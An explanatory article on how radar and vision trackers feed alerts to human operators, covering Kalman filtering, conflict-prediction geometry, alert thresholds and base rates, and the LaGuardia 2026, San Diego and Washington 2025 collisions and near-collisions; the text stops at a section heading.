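# Safety of systems in which an automated tracker alerts a human decision-maker

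## The chain from sensor to human decision

Air traffic controllers, drivers, air defence crews and satellite operators all work with machines that follow moving objects and warn of danger. Most of these machines share a layout. Sensors such as radar or cameras take repeated readings. Software called a tracker turns the readings into tracks, continuing records of each object's position, motion and identity, and of how uncertain those estimates are. An alert rule uses the tracks to determine whether and when to warn a person, who then decides what to do. In some systems the tracker is classical radar software, built from equations written by engineers. In others, a neural network trained on images first picks out the people and vehicles.

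A well-documented example is the conflict alert in air traffic control, which warns that two aircraft are, or soon will be, too close. In Europe it is called short term conflict alert (STCA). Controllers already look for such conflicts on their screens, but human attention is selective and they can overlook two converging aircraft. *Guidelines for Short Term Conflict Alert* (2017), published by EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for the safety of air navigation, gives this as the reason for adding separate alerting logic. Controllers have mostly welcomed the alert. *Flight to the Future* (1997), a US National Research Council study of human factors in air traffic control, notes that occasional false alarms may irritate controllers, but also reports their concern when equipment failures made the alert unavailable.

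### From radar reading to track

Suppose two light aircraft, A and B, fly at the same height. One minute before they pass each other, B is 6,000 metres ahead of A, measured along the direction in which they are closing, and 900 metres off to one side. The distance ahead shrinks by 100 metres every second. If neither aircraft turns, they will pass 900 metres apart. The controller's system has a rule to alert whenever it predicts a pass closer than 1,000 metres within the next 60 seconds. (The numbers are made up for convenience. Real conflict alerts set the horizontal distance in nautical miles and apply a vertical test as well.)

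A radar sweeps the sky every five seconds. Each sweep ideally yields one reading from A and one from B, each off by some tens of metres, but sometimes there are also readings from reflections. Detection means separating the readings worth keeping from the noise. In camera systems, a neural network draws a box around each possible object and scores how strongly it matches, and the software discards boxes that score below a cut-off.

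The tracker then performs data association, which means deciding which existing track each new reading belongs to. It has predicted positions for A and B, and in the simplest scheme it gives each track the reading nearest its predicted position. This works well when the aircraft are kilometres apart but becomes unreliable when they are close together, which is when the alert matters most. Extra information helps, such as the identity code from an aircraft's transponder or, in video, the object's appearance.

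A single stray reading should not create an aircraft on the screen, so trackers commonly wait for several successive readings before they confirm a new track. With three readings at five-second intervals, confirmation takes ten seconds, and in that time A and B have closed by a kilometre. If an object then yields no reading for a while, the tracker must at some point drop its track, and dropping it too early or too late can cause errors. *SimpleTrack* (2021), a study of three-dimensional tracking for road scenes, found that tracks ended too early were the main cause of identity errors. A new association method had already cut early endings by 86% for vehicles and 70% for pedestrians, yet they still accounted for 88% and 72% of the remaining identity errors. The video tracker in *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking with a Deep Association Metric* (2017) made 781 identity errors, down from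 its predecessor's 1,423. But because it kept tracks for a long time, sporadic false detections of fixed scenery were more often added to them, which commonly produced stable, stationary tracks that matched no real target.

*SimpleTrack* also shows that a tracker can lose objects that the detector found. The detector alone missed 21.5% of the objects present. The tracker raised that share by 11.9 percentage points, mostly because it withheld objects whose detection score was low at that moment.

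### How a Kalman filter predicts and corrects

Radar readings are too noisy to use raw. This is a particular problem for speed, because two positions that are each 50 metres out can give a badly wrong velocity. The usual remedy is the Kalman filter, which R. E. Kalman published in 1960. *An Introduction to the Kalman Filter* (Welch and Bishop, 1995) presents it as a cycle of two steps.

The filter first predicts. B was 6,000 metres ahead and closing at 100 metres a second, so five seconds later it should be 5,500 metres ahead. Say that this prediction has a standard error of 40 metres. Then the filter corrects. The next sweep puts B at 5,600 metres, and the radar has a standard error of 80 metres. Prediction and reading disagree by 100 metres. The filter moves its estimate part of the way towards the reading, and the fraction, called the gain, depends on how the two uncertainties compare:

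K = 40² / (40² + 80²) = 0.2

The new estimate is therefore 5,500 + 0.2 × 100 = 5,520 metres, and its standard error drops to about 36 metres, lower than that of either the prediction or the radar alone. A full filter estimates position and velocity together, so the same 100-metre difference also adjusts the estimated speed. The gain can range from 0, when the prediction is perfect and the readings have no effect, to 1, when the sensor is perfect and the filter uses each reading as its estimate.

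This balance depends on two settings, the sensor noise and the process noise. Engineers can usually measure the sensor noise before the system goes into service. The process noise, which represents how far an object may depart from its assumed motion, is harder to set because, as Welch and Bishop explain, nobody can observe the true motion directly. Raising it makes the track respond faster to a turn but also makes the track's velocity jitter. In a position-only filter with a gain of 0.2, four-fifths of the error from a sudden displacement remains after the first correction, and about half remains after three sweeps, or fifteen seconds.

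The filter's estimate of its own error also needs some caution. *Kalman Filtering for Traffic Management*, a textbook chapter on radar tracking, lists this estimate among the filter's outputs but assumes an accurate model of the object's motion and of the noise. In the basic filter, the estimate depends only on the settings, not on the values of the readings, so engineers can compute it in advance if the settings are constant. If B turns sharply, its track can therefore fall hundreds of metres behind while the estimated error stays at 36 metres.

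### From track to alert

The alert rule now has a position and a velocity for each aircraft. Subtracting A's from B's gives the relative position r and the relative velocity v. If both aircraft hold their course and speed, their distance after t seconds is |r + v t|, and a little calculus finds the moment at which it is smallest:

t* = −(r·v) / |v|²

The miss distance, the separation at that moment, is |r + v t*|. *Coordination Logic for Repulsive Resolution Maneuvers*, a NASA paper by Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle on avoiding collisions between aircraft, uses the same formula and adds that the aircraft are converging exactly when r·v is negative. For A and B, r is (6,000, 900) metres and v is (−100, 0) metres per second, so t* = 600,000 / 10,000 = 60 seconds. The miss distance is 900 metres, which is under the limit, so this is a conflict under the rule.

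If the tracker's velocity is wrong by 5 metres per second sideways, the position predicted 60 seconds ahead is wrong by 5 × 60 = 300 metres. If the error points away from A, the computed miss distance is about 1,200 metres and the rule finds no conflict. This can happen even when the current positions on the screen are perfect. An error of the same size along the line of closing has a milder effect. With a closing speed of 95 instead of 100 metres per second, the miss distance is still 900 metres, but t* becomes 63 seconds and the conflict enters the 60-second window about three seconds late.

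Looking further ahead would give the controller more time, but at 120 seconds the same velocity error would produce a position error of 600 metres. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), say that a longer look-ahead in traffic displays for pilots makes future paths less certain and so makes false alerts more of a problem. The formula also assumes straight flight, so no look-ahead time gives much warning of an aircraft that turns without notice into another's path.

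Real alert rules add conditions to this calculation. The reference STCA system described by EUROCONTROL (2009) requires that both tracks have a known altitude and sufficient quality, that both lie inside defined regions, and that the control centre is responsible for at least one of the aircraft. Each condition removes unwanted alerts but can also suppress a wanted one. For instance, most systems exclude aircraft that report no altitude, because such an aircraft could in principle conflict with traffic at every height, and including it without further assumptions would produce a very large number of alerts. The reference system also has settings for how many times the rule must find a conflict before it alerts. If the rule must find a conflict between A and B three times in succession, and does so at 60, 55 and 50 seconds before their closest approach, the alert sounds at 50 seconds.

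### The controller's share of the time

EUROCONTROL's guidelines require an alert to attract the controller's attention and identify the aircraft involved. A conflict alert normally does no more than this, so the controller has to work out the remedy. The guidelines describe the response as two loosely connected loops, one on the ground and one in the air. The controller takes in the alert, chooses an action, issues an instruction and listens for the pilot to read it back. The pilot accepts the instruction and reconfigures the aircraft, and both then check that the manoeuvre is working.

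For A and B, suppose an aircraft needs to turn for 20 seconds to get clear. The alert comes 50 seconds before closest approach, an interval EUROCONTROL calls the warning time. The lead time, from the alert to the last moment when action can still prevent harm, is only 30 seconds. If the controller takes 10 seconds to understand the situation and the radio exchange takes another 10, the remaining 10 seconds would be used up by one slow track confirmation upstream.

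### What each tracker error does to the alert

| Tracker error | In the case of A and B | Effect on the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | B has no track | None: the rule has no pair to test |
| Merged objects | One track stands for both aircraft | None between A and B |
| Ghost track | A radar reflection near A acquires its own track | False |
| Identity switch | B's label passes to a third aircraft, C | About the wrong object |
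| Wrong class | The system files B under a type that the rule ignores or treats leniently | None, or late |
| Lag | B has turned towards A, but its track still points straight ahead | Late (or false, if B has turned away) |
| Wrong uncertainty | The track's stated error is far too small or too large | None, late or false |

A ghost can also arise when one aircraft's readings split into two tracks, so that the aircraft appears to conflict with itself. EUROCONTROL names split tracks and radar reflections as typical causes of false alerts. If a track's stated error is too small, the filter gives new readings too little weight and lags behind a turn, or the association step rejects a genuine reading as too far off. If the stated error is too large, a cautious rule may alert for harmless pairs of aircraft, while a rule that screens out poor tracks may drop the pair altogether.

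Identity errors vary most in their consequences, but the usual scores don't show this. *MOTChallenge* (2020), a benchmark for tracking people and vehicles in video, counts a switch whenever a real object's matching track differs from its last known one. That count includes both objects whose tracks ended and restarted under a new number and labels that moved to a neighbouring object. *Discriminative and Efficient Label Propagation on Complementary Graphs for Multi-Object Tracking* (2015) counts the two cases separately and treats a track that starts following another object as the worse one, because it can mislead every later interpretation. A restarted track has no history and needs several readings to establish a usable velocity, so the alert comes late. A label that moves to another aircraft can lead the controller to give one pilot an instruction meant for another.

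### Thresholds and rare dangers

Signal detection theory, a framework that psychologists and engineers use for decisions under noise, sorts the outcomes of an alert rule into four types: hits (alerts for real dangers), misses (real dangers without alerts), false alarms (alerts without a danger) and correct rejections (no alert and no danger). The threshold is the strength of evidence at which the rule alerts, which for A and B is the 1,000-metre limit. Raising it to 1,300 metres prevents the 5-metre-per-second error from causing a miss, but the rule then also alerts for pairs that will pass at a safe 1,250 metres. Some of the extra alerts are false because the prediction was wrong. Others are nuisance alerts, which are correct by the rule but of no use to the controller.

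Lowering the alert threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Only better sensors, tracking or prediction can reduce both. In Wickens and Colcombe's experiments with student pilots, a simulated alert with a neutral threshold made ten misses and ten false alarms in 80 encounters. With a lower threshold, it made four misses and sixteen false alarms. The National Research Council describes a 1994 case in which software on a DC-9 reduced the sensitivity of the wind shear warning while the flaps were moving, to suppress nuisance alarms. It suppressed them, but it also kept the warning silent during a severe microburst, a violent downdraught, at Charlotte, North Carolina.

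The share of alerts that are true also depends on the base rate of danger, which is the proportion of encounters that are dangerous. Suppose a system detects 99% of dangerous encounters and gives a false alarm in only 1% of safe ones, and one encounter in 10,000 is dangerous. In a million encounters, 100 are dangerous, and the system detects 99 of them. The other 999,900 are safe, and 1% of those produce 9,999 false alarms. The controller therefore hears 10,098 alerts, of which only about 1% are true. Raising detection to 100% would barely change this share. To make half the alerts true, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.01%.

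In a similar case from the National Research Council, with a hit rate of 0.999, a false alarm rate of 0.0594 and one dangerous event in a thousand, only about one alarm in 60 is true. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) applies the same reasoning to cars. The council also cites an analysis in which Farber and Paley argue against reducing false alarms for drivers as close to zero as possible. Rear-end collisions are so rare in one person's life that a system without false alarms would first sound just before a crash, and a driver who had never heard it might not respond promptly.

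### Acting on alerts and relying on silence

The system stays silent in 989,902 of the same million encounters, and only one of those is dangerous. So a person could have good reason to doubt each alert and still trust the silence. Researchers therefore distinguish compliance, which is acting when the system alerts, from reliance, which is relaxing or attending to other work when it does not. In theory, compliance should depend only on the share of alerts that are true, and reliance only on the share of silences that are safe.

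False alerts can reduce people's trust in a system's silence as well as in its alerts. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler asked 60 students to find the digit 3 in blurred images. Before each image, a red cue indicated that the digit was there or a green cue indicated that it was not. The researchers varied the accuracy of one colour while holding the other at 90%. When only 75% of red cues were correct, students stopped relying on the green cue, although it was as accurate as before. The accuracy of the green cue had no detectable effect on how far students followed the red one. The result is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size, because the groups were small and half of all images contained the digit, whereas midair conflicts are rare.

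In Wickens and Colcombe's experiment, student pilots with the lower alert threshold complied less with the alerts but did better at the flying task they performed at the same time, as one would expect if they relied more on silence. This need not contradict the results of Wiczorek and colleagues, because lowering the threshold also removed misses and so made silence safer to rely on, whereas Wiczorek and colleagues kept the accuracy of the green cue fixed. Field data from control rooms and roads are needed to determine how strong either effect is in practice.

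### Multiplying the stages

The chain resolves a dangerous encounter only if every stage succeeds. Suppose the tracker holds separate and accurate tracks of both aircraft in 98% of dangerous encounters. When it does, the rule alerts in time in 95% of cases, and when the alert is timely, the controller and pilots resolve the conflict in 90%. The chain then succeeds with probability 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.84. Of 1,000 dangerous encounters, the tracker fails in 20, the rule in another 49 and the human response in another 93.

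The rates can be multiplied only because each is conditional on the stage before it. The 90% has to come from people responding to the alerts that this tracker and this rule produce, with their delays and false alarms. A figure from a simulator in which attentive controllers receive clear, well-timed warnings would be too high. One reason, given in EUROCONTROL's guidelines, is that whatever kept a controller from noticing the conflict may also keep him or her from recognising why the alert has sounded. The collision avoidance equipment on board the aircraft cannot simply be multiplied in as an independent last safeguard. Like the conflict alert, it depends on working transponders, and a dead transponder can disable both, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

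The rates also change together when engineers adjust the system. Suppose they lower the alert threshold and timely alerts rise from 95% to 99%, but the additional false alarms reduce compliance, so people resolve 85% of alerted conflicts instead of 90%. The alert rule performs better, but the chain's success rate falls from 0.84 to 0.82.

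## The LaGuardia runway collision of 2026, where the tracker could not separate the vehicles

Late on 22 March 2026, a regional jet landing at LaGuardia Airport in New York hit a fire truck crossing the runway. Both pilots died and 39 other people went to hospital. The control tower had ASDE-X (Airport Surface Detection Equipment, Model X), which tracks aircraft and vehicles on the ground and warns controllers of likely collisions, but it gave no alert.

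Most of the known facts come from the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. The report describes the sequence of events but does not name a cause. The investigation was still open in mid-October 2026, according to AVweb's *Business Jet Takes Off Without Clearance At LaGuardia*.

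### How ASDE-X builds its picture

ASDE-X uses several kinds of data. Surface radar, which typically updates about once a second, detects anything that reflects radio waves but cannot identify it. Multilateration locates objects that carry a transponder by comparing when the same transmission reaches several receivers around the airport. Radio waves travel about 1,000 feet in a microsecond, so if one receiver gets the signal a microsecond before another, the transmitter is about 1,000 feet closer to it. The positions that fit this difference lie on a curve. A third receiver adds a second curve, and the transmitter is where the two cross. Many aircraft and some vehicles also use satellites to determine their position and then broadcast it, a method called ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast). For aircraft in the air, ASDE-X also receives data from the computers that serve approach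 control.

The tracker fuses all this into one track for each object. A transponder gives it a more accurate position and attaches an identity to every report. The identity makes data association easy, because two reports with different codes cannot come from the same truck, however close together they are. With radar alone, the tracker has only positions to go by. The tracker is classical surveillance software, not learned image recognition. WTOP News' *What to know about the safety system that failed* (2026) dates the software to the late 1990s.

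The alert rule then has to establish from the tracks whether two objects will be on the same runway at the same time. A simple limit on miss distance, as for the light aircraft A and B, would be of little use at an airport, because jets routinely pass close in front of trucks waiting at the hold line, the painted line where traffic must stop before a runway. The rule needs one track that gives the jet's arrival time and another that places the truck on the runway or on its way there.

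### Seven vehicles and two radar targets

At 23:31:42, an aircraft near terminal B declared an emergency. Four fire trucks, a tool truck, a truck with airstairs and a police vehicle set out to help and gathered on taxiway D to cross runway 4. None of the seven vehicles had a transponder.

Surface radars are usually required to separate objects 20 metres apart, so vehicles in a tight group can return a single echo. At LaGuardia the radar detected the vehicles only intermittently, and their echoes kept merging and separating as the distances between the vehicles changed. According to the NTSB, ASDE-X could not establish high-confidence tracks from these echoes. At the time of the accident its display showed two radar targets near where the group had gathered, instead of seven vehicles in their actual positions. The system had no track of the fire truck that it could relate to the jet's track,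 so it predicted no conflict.

An invented example shows why a designer would not want the alert rule to act on tracks like these. Two trucks are parked 10 metres apart. In one second the radar returns two echoes, and in the next it returns a single echo halfway between them. A tracker following either truck records a jump of 5 metres in a second, or about 10 knots. The fire truck was moving at 10 knots four seconds after it set off for the runway. A rule that acted on such tracks would give false alerts for parked vehicles, but ignoring the tracks would mean missing the vehicle that really moved.

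WTOP News' explainer notes that ASDE-X tracks vehicles by radar even when they have no transmitter. This is easier with a lone truck on an empty taxiway than with seven in a queue, and the preliminary findings suggest that the tracker failed only because the vehicles both lacked transponders and were close together. The NTSB mentions no breakdown, and technicians had carried out the weekly maintenance the day before.

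### From the landing clearance to the impact

Two controllers were in the tower, which was normal for the hour. One was coordinating the response to the emergency. The other, the local controller, was responsible for the runways and had also taken over the radio frequency for ground traffic. Because of delays, arrivals and departures after 10 p.m. were more than double the number scheduled (WTOP News, *Key takeaways from a report into the deadly plane crash at LaGuardia*, 2026). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, has since moved to dismiss two other controllers who had reportedly left about an hour early (Ryan, *FAA Moves To Fire LaGuardia Controllers*, 2026).

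The fire truck's radio call sign was "Truck 1". The NTSB puts the impact roughly two seconds after 23:37:22, or at about 23:37:24.

| Time | Seconds before impact | Event | Jet's distance from taxiway D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23:35:07 | 137 | Controller clears the jet to land | about 5 miles from the runway |
| 23:36:51 | 33 | Red runway entrance lights come on at taxiway D | 1.2 nautical miles |
| 23:37:04 | 20 | Controller clears "Truck 1 and company" to cross | 4,400 feet |
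| 23:37:07 | 17 | Truck 1 reads back the clearance and starts to move | 3,700 feet |
| 23:37:12 | 12 | Controller gives another aircraft a taxi instruction, then tells Truck 1 to stop | 2,550 feet |
| 23:37:17 | 7 | Jet's main wheels touch down; Truck 1 has passed the hold line | 1,450 feet |
| 23:37:20 | 4 | Controller again tells Truck 1 to stop | not stated |
| 23:37:21 | 3 | Entrance lights go out | not stated |
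| 23:37:22 | 2 | Truck 1 enters the runway | 400 feet |
| 23:37:24 | 0 | Impact, with the jet at about 90 knots | 0 |

The vehicles had first called the tower at 23:35:47, but another transmission on the same frequency drowned out the call. The jet was then 97 seconds from the point of impact. Truck 1 later took about 15 seconds to reach the runway from its waiting position, so an answer to the first call might have let at least the leading vehicles cross safely. The vehicles called again at 23:36:21, and 23 seconds passed before the controller asked which vehicle needed to cross.

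### How much time an alert could have added

The preliminary report does not give the alert rule's thresholds, so one can only put bounds on when a working alert would have sounded. No rule based on tracks could have reacted to the crossing clearance itself, because the controller gave it by voice while the truck was still standing about 460 feet from the runway.

The truck began to move at 23:37:07. Suppose the tracker needed three one-second updates to confirm the movement. A rule that alerts as soon as any vehicle moves towards a runway with a jet about to land would then have triggered at about 23:37:10, 14 seconds before impact. It would also trigger for every truck that drives up to the hold line and correctly stops, so controllers would hear a great many nuisance alerts.

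A rule that projects both tracks forward in a straight line would have been slower. At 23:37:11 the truck was moving at 10 knots (17 feet per second) and had 410 feet to go, so it seemed to be 24 seconds from the runway. The jet was about 12 seconds from the crossing and would apparently have passed well before the truck arrived. But the truck was accelerating. By 23:37:17 it was moving at 24 miles per hour (35 feet per second) with roughly 200 feet left, which put it about six seconds from the runway when the jet was about seven seconds from the crossing. Between those two times, a straight-line prediction would have changed from a safe pass to a collision. A rule that waited until the truck crossed the hold line would have triggered an alert at about the same time or a little later.

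The controller also made his first stop call in this interval. The NTSB places it immediately after the taxi instruction of 23:37:12, while WTOP News puts it nine seconds before the crash, at about 23:37:15. Only the very sensitive rule would have sounded an alert clearly before he saw the danger. It would have alerted him two to five seconds earlier, minus the time he needed to take in the alert.

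An alarm at 23:37:10 might still have kept the controller from radioing the taxiing aircraft, and it might have led him to order the jet to go around, meaning break off the landing and climb away. The second controller would have heard the alarm too. At that moment the jet was between 30 and 87 feet above the ground, and it touched down seven seconds later. The preliminary report does not consider whether a go-around from there would have cleared the truck.

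The delay in responding to the stop calls was probably longer than the time an alert would have gained. The truck's turret operator told investigators that he heard "stop stop stop" on the tower frequency but did not know who it was for. He understood when he heard the words again with the truck's call sign, and then noticed that they were already on the runway. If a driver takes 1.5 seconds to brake and the truck then loses 10 feet per second of speed every second, the truck could have stopped within about 40 feet at 10 knots, its speed shortly before the first call, when it had some 400 feet left. By the second call, at 23:37:20, it was doing 29 miles per hour and would have needed about 150 feet. It had just over 100, so it could no longer have stopped in time.

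None of this settles whether the missing alert mattered. Two days after the crash, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said more work was needed to determine whether an alert could have prevented it, according to AP's *Fire truck in LaGuardia crash lacked equipment*. But the timing gives reason to doubt that a transponder on the truck would have saved the pilots. The truck moved for only 17 seconds before the impact, and an alert 26 seconds before the Washington midair collision of 2025 did not prevent that crash.

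### The red lights and the truck's tablet

ASDE-X did produce one warning that night, for the truck. LaGuardia is one of 20 US airports with runway status lights, which include red runway entrance lights set along the taxiway from the hold line to the runway. ASDE-X switches on the entrance lights when an aircraft is approaching to land or about to take off. This requires a good track of the aircraft but no track of the vehicles, so the system's failure to separate the seven trucks did not affect the lights. The lights at taxiway D came on 33 seconds before the impact and 13 seconds before the controller cleared the truck to cross. The truck then drove towards the red lights for about 14 seconds.

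John Cox, a former airline pilot, told reporters for a WTOP News article that the truck should never have entered the runway against the lights, even with the controller's permission, because the lights mean that an aircraft is on the runway or about to be. Another safety expert, Jeff Guzzetti, said that the lights may have been hard to see in the dark on wet pavement. The preliminary report does not say whether the crew saw them. If they did, they had contradictory signals: a red light and a spoken clearance from the controller, who normally decides whether a vehicle may enter the runway.

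The lights went out about three seconds before the collision, as designed. After an aircraft touches down, the system switches them off at each taxiway in turn, two to three seconds before the aircraft gets there. This makes sense for a vehicle stopped at the hold line, which could hardly reach the runway in that time. But Truck 1 was already moving at about 30 miles per hour and had almost reached the runway. It could no longer have stopped, so the timing of the switch-off probably made no difference to the outcome. However, a driver who first looked at the lights in those last three seconds would have seen no warning.

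The crew also had a tablet that showed the truck's position and other vehicles and aircraft on the airport. It could give visual and aural alerts when the truck approached a runway, but it could not detect or warn of an impending collision. Because such an alert depends only on the truck's position, it is the same for a safe crossing as for a fatal one, and a crew with permission to cross would expect it. The NTSB has kept the tablet to download its data and has not said whether it gave an alert.

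### San Diego, where the alert came in time

On 11 August 2023 a controller in San Diego cleared a Cessna Citation business jet to land, and about 50 seconds later told a Southwest Airlines Boeing 737 to line up on the same runway and wait. AeroInside's *Southwest B737 at San Diego on Aug 11th 2023* (2023) gives this interval and adds that the Citation's crew asked about two minutes later whether they were still cleared to land. By then the controller was absorbed in a call to a radar facility about an unrelated aircraft, and the supervisor was trying to fix a printer, according to the NTSB's final report as described in Funk's *Planes ‘come within 100ft of colliding after air traffic controllers distracted’* (2025). ASDE-X gave visual and aural alerts, the controller ordered the Citation to go around, and it passed about 100 feet above the 737.

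Funk credits the alert with preventing a crash. AIN (2023), an aviation news service, suggested soon after the event that the crew's question may also have drawn the controllers' attention, since the order to go around came immediately after it. The published accounts don't give the time of the alert, so it is uncertain how much the alert contributed.

Tracking was far easier in San Diego than at LaGuardia. Both objects were aircraft with transponders, well apart, and one was standing on the runway. The conflict had also existed for about two minutes before the Citation arrived, whereas at LaGuardia it arose when the truck started to move. The remedy in San Diego was an order to a crew that was still in the air and already asking about the runway.

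In June 2021, the same airport had a runway incident in which the alert was better timed. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, a Southwest 737 was about 1.2 miles from landing when ASDE-X alerted the tower that another aircraft occupied the runway and called for a mandatory go-around. At a typical approach speed, that gave roughly half a minute of warning. The controller ordered the go-around, but the 737's crew was transmitting at the same moment and never heard the order. The other aircraft was leaving the runway on an instruction the controller had given 11 seconds before the alert, and the 737's crew steered to one side of it and landed. The tracker, alert rule and controller had all worked, and the NTSB named the blocked radio call as the probable cause.

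### Transmitters for vehicles

Before the crash, the FAA had encouraged airports with ASDE-X to fit their vehicles with transmitters that broadcast position and call sign by ADS-B. It did so in *Improve Airfield Safety with Vehicle Movement Area Transmitters*, a notice to airport operators dated 12 May 2025. The advice was voluntary, and federal grants were available to help pay for the transmitters. The notice also promoted devices that sound an alarm when a vehicle comes near a runway, much as the LaGuardia truck's tablet could do.

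The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which operates LaGuardia, had begun a trial of transmitters at Newark in December 2025 but had not fitted them to LaGuardia's emergency vehicles. After the preliminary report, it announced that it would equip emergency vehicles at its three major airports. For *LaGuardia runway crash highlights importance of transponders on airport vehicles*, CBS News asked all 35 airports with ASDE-X about their practice. Twenty-six used at least some transmitters, and a few of these, including Boston and Denver, required any truck without one to get permission before going near a runway. Five more, including LaGuardia, were planning to install them, two did not use them and two did not reply. Rick Castaldo, a retired FAA engineer who helped install ASDE-X, told CBS News that the obstacle was money and proposed that the FAA withhold grants from airports that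 do not equip their vehicles.

In May 2026 the FAA (2026) announced that it would spend $16.5 million to equip about 1,900 of its own vehicles with transmitters, or less than $9,000 each. It still only recommended transmitters for vehicles owned by airports and airlines. The NTSB had not recommended them before the crash, although Homendy said afterwards that they should be standard equipment. CBS News noted that the agency had not said whether a transponder would have prevented the collision.

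A transmitter matters even more at the smaller airports that are getting surface surveillance for the first time. The FAA's cheaper system for them, the Surface Awareness Initiative, relies on ADS-B, and according to the agency's 2025 notice, vehicles without transmitters do not appear on the tower display. An unequipped truck at LaGuardia could at least show up as an unnamed radar target. Walsh (2026) reports in *FAA Deploys 100th Surface Surveillance System in ATC Modernization Push* that the FAA had installed 100 of these systems by September 2026, with 220 airports due to receive them.

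Even with better tracking, an alert in the tower would reach the driver only through the controller and the radio. The NTSB has recommended for several years that alerts about runway traffic also go directly to flight crews. It repeated this in its 2024 findings on a near-collision in Austin, Texas, summarised in *Air Traffic Control Issues, Lack of Safety Technology Led to Near-Collision*. Honeywell has a cockpit system that gives pilots aural and visual alerts when they are on a collision course. The company plans to study the system in ground vehicles with Phoenix's aviation department, according to Daleo (2026) in *3 Phoenix Airports to Test Runway Safety System for Ground Vehicles*. An alert inside the truck's cab would remove the doubt about who had to stop, provided the system had reliable positions for both the truck and the aircraft.

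## The Washington midair collision of 2025, where the alert came 26 seconds before impact

On 29 January 2025, about 14 months before the LaGuardia crash, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and American Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet, collided over the Potomac River half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people aboard died. Unlike the LaGuardia tracker, which never formed a usable track of the fire truck, the tracker in Washington followed both aircraft, and a conflict alert sounded in the control tower 26 seconds before impact. The fullest account is the NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

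The tracker was classical radar software at the approach control centre for the Washington area, and its output appeared on displays in the tower. Wrong transponder settings kept the helicopter from broadcasting its position by ADS-B, but the transponder still answered radar signals. According to the NTSB, a broadcast would not have appreciably changed the timing of the conflict alert.

### The last two minutes

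The jet was approaching runway 1 from the south when the controller asked its crew to land on runway 33 instead, which would leave more room for departures. The jet had to swing out to the right and then turn left towards the runway, crossing a published helicopter route along the east bank of the river.

About 117 seconds before impact, the controller told the helicopter, call sign PAT25, that a jet just south of the Wilson Bridge was circling to runway 33. Because of radio interference, the crew didn't hear the word "circling." The instructor pilot replied almost at once that he had the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation, in which the pilot takes responsibility for seeing and avoiding the other aircraft and no minimum distance applies. The controller approved. The jet was then 6.5 nautical miles away, one of five airplanes approaching from the south in the dark, and the NTSB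 concluded that the instructor had probably picked out the wrong one. The tracker had labeled the aircraft correctly, but the helicopter crew had to work out by eye which one the controller meant.

For the next minute and a half the controller dealt with other traffic. The conflict alert began 26 seconds before impact. It sounded a tone, flashed "CA" next to both aircraft on the display and added an entry to a list of conflicts. Seven seconds later the aircraft were 1.05 nautical miles apart and closing at about 200 knots, so they must have been about 1.4 nautical miles (1.6 statute miles) apart when the alert started.

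Twenty seconds before impact, the controller asked the helicopter crew about the jet, a CRJ: "PAT two five do you have the C-R-J in sight?" At 17 seconds he told them to pass behind it. One of the helicopter's pilots pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds while the controller was speaking, which blocked the words "pass behind". At 15 seconds the instructor said he had an aircraft in sight and again requested visual separation. The controller approved it again and turned to an airliner crew that was calling him for the third time.

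The conflict alert stopped seven seconds before impact and resumed only as the aircraft collided. Anyone relying on it would have had reason to think the conflict was over. Six seconds before impact, the instructor told the pilot flying the helicopter to come left, adding "I think that's why he's asking". A left turn would have taken the helicopter away from the airplanes landing on runway 1, but the jet was coming from the left. The jet's crew pulled up about one second before impact.

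### Why the controller asked a question

The controller took about six seconds to respond to the alert, part of which he spent finishing an exchange with a medical helicopter 16 miles to the west. This was not slow compared with the results of a study the NTSB cites (Crutchfield et al., 2021), in which expert tower controllers' average times to detect abnormal events ranged from 14 to 204 seconds. However, those times were measured from the start of the event, and the conflict over the Potomac had been developing before the alert sounded. The controller also recalled noticing the conflict during his own scan, so it is uncertain how much the alert contributed.

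The content of the controller's message matters more than its timing. Under FAA rules, a controller who recognises that two aircraft are dangerously close must issue a safety alert as a first priority. The controller must tell the pilot where the other aircraft is and, if feasible, give a turn, climb or descent to make "immediately". The controller's question didn't tell the helicopter crew where to look, and he never warned the jet's crew about the helicopter.

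The controller probably still had time to give a safety alert. If he had begun one 20 seconds before impact and taken six seconds to say it, and the pilots had reacted within the five seconds that cockpit collision avoidance equipment is designed to allow, they would have had nine seconds to manoeuvre. The actual exchange took about five seconds and changed neither aircraft's course. The NTSB concluded that a standard safety alert would have allowed either crew to act immediately to avert the collision.

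The NTSB attributes the controller's wording to workload. To issue a safety alert, a controller has to work out the traffic's direction and distance as seen from the cockpit and choose a manoeuvre. Asking about the jet and then telling the helicopter to pass behind it took less mental effort.

The controller had little capacity to spare because he was doing two jobs, one for airplanes and one for helicopters. He felt "a little overwhelmed" when he had ten aircraft. Some minutes later, about 90 seconds before the impact, he was responsible for 12, and in the last two minutes he and the pilots exchanged 29 transmissions. Enough staff were on duty to split the work, leaving him with the seven airplanes and a colleague with the five helicopters. But some controllers preferred to combine the jobs because they then didn't have to coordinate with each other. The NTSB says only that the helicopter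 "might have" received a better and earlier warning if the jobs had been separate.

The controller also expected the helicopter to stay clear because its crew had said they could see the jet. Visual separation was the usual way of keeping helicopters and airplanes apart at this airport, and it had worked many times before. With his question, he was checking on an existing arrangement, and a "yes" appeared to confirm it, but the crew would have given the same answer if they were watching the wrong airplane.

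The instruction to pass behind the jet might have exposed the mistake if the crew had heard it. The instructor's reply did not repeat the instruction, a sign that he had missed it, but the controller had no equipment to show that another transmission had blocked his own. The NTSB has recommended such equipment. It also found that the helicopter crew could not hear the jet's pilots accept runway 33 because the two aircraft were on separate radio frequencies.

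Two other people in the tower could have noticed the danger. The assistant controller heard the alert while she was writing down what the helicopters were doing. The supervisor, who had worked that position for more than two hours without a break, did not recall the alert but saw the collision.

### The same alarm for every conflict

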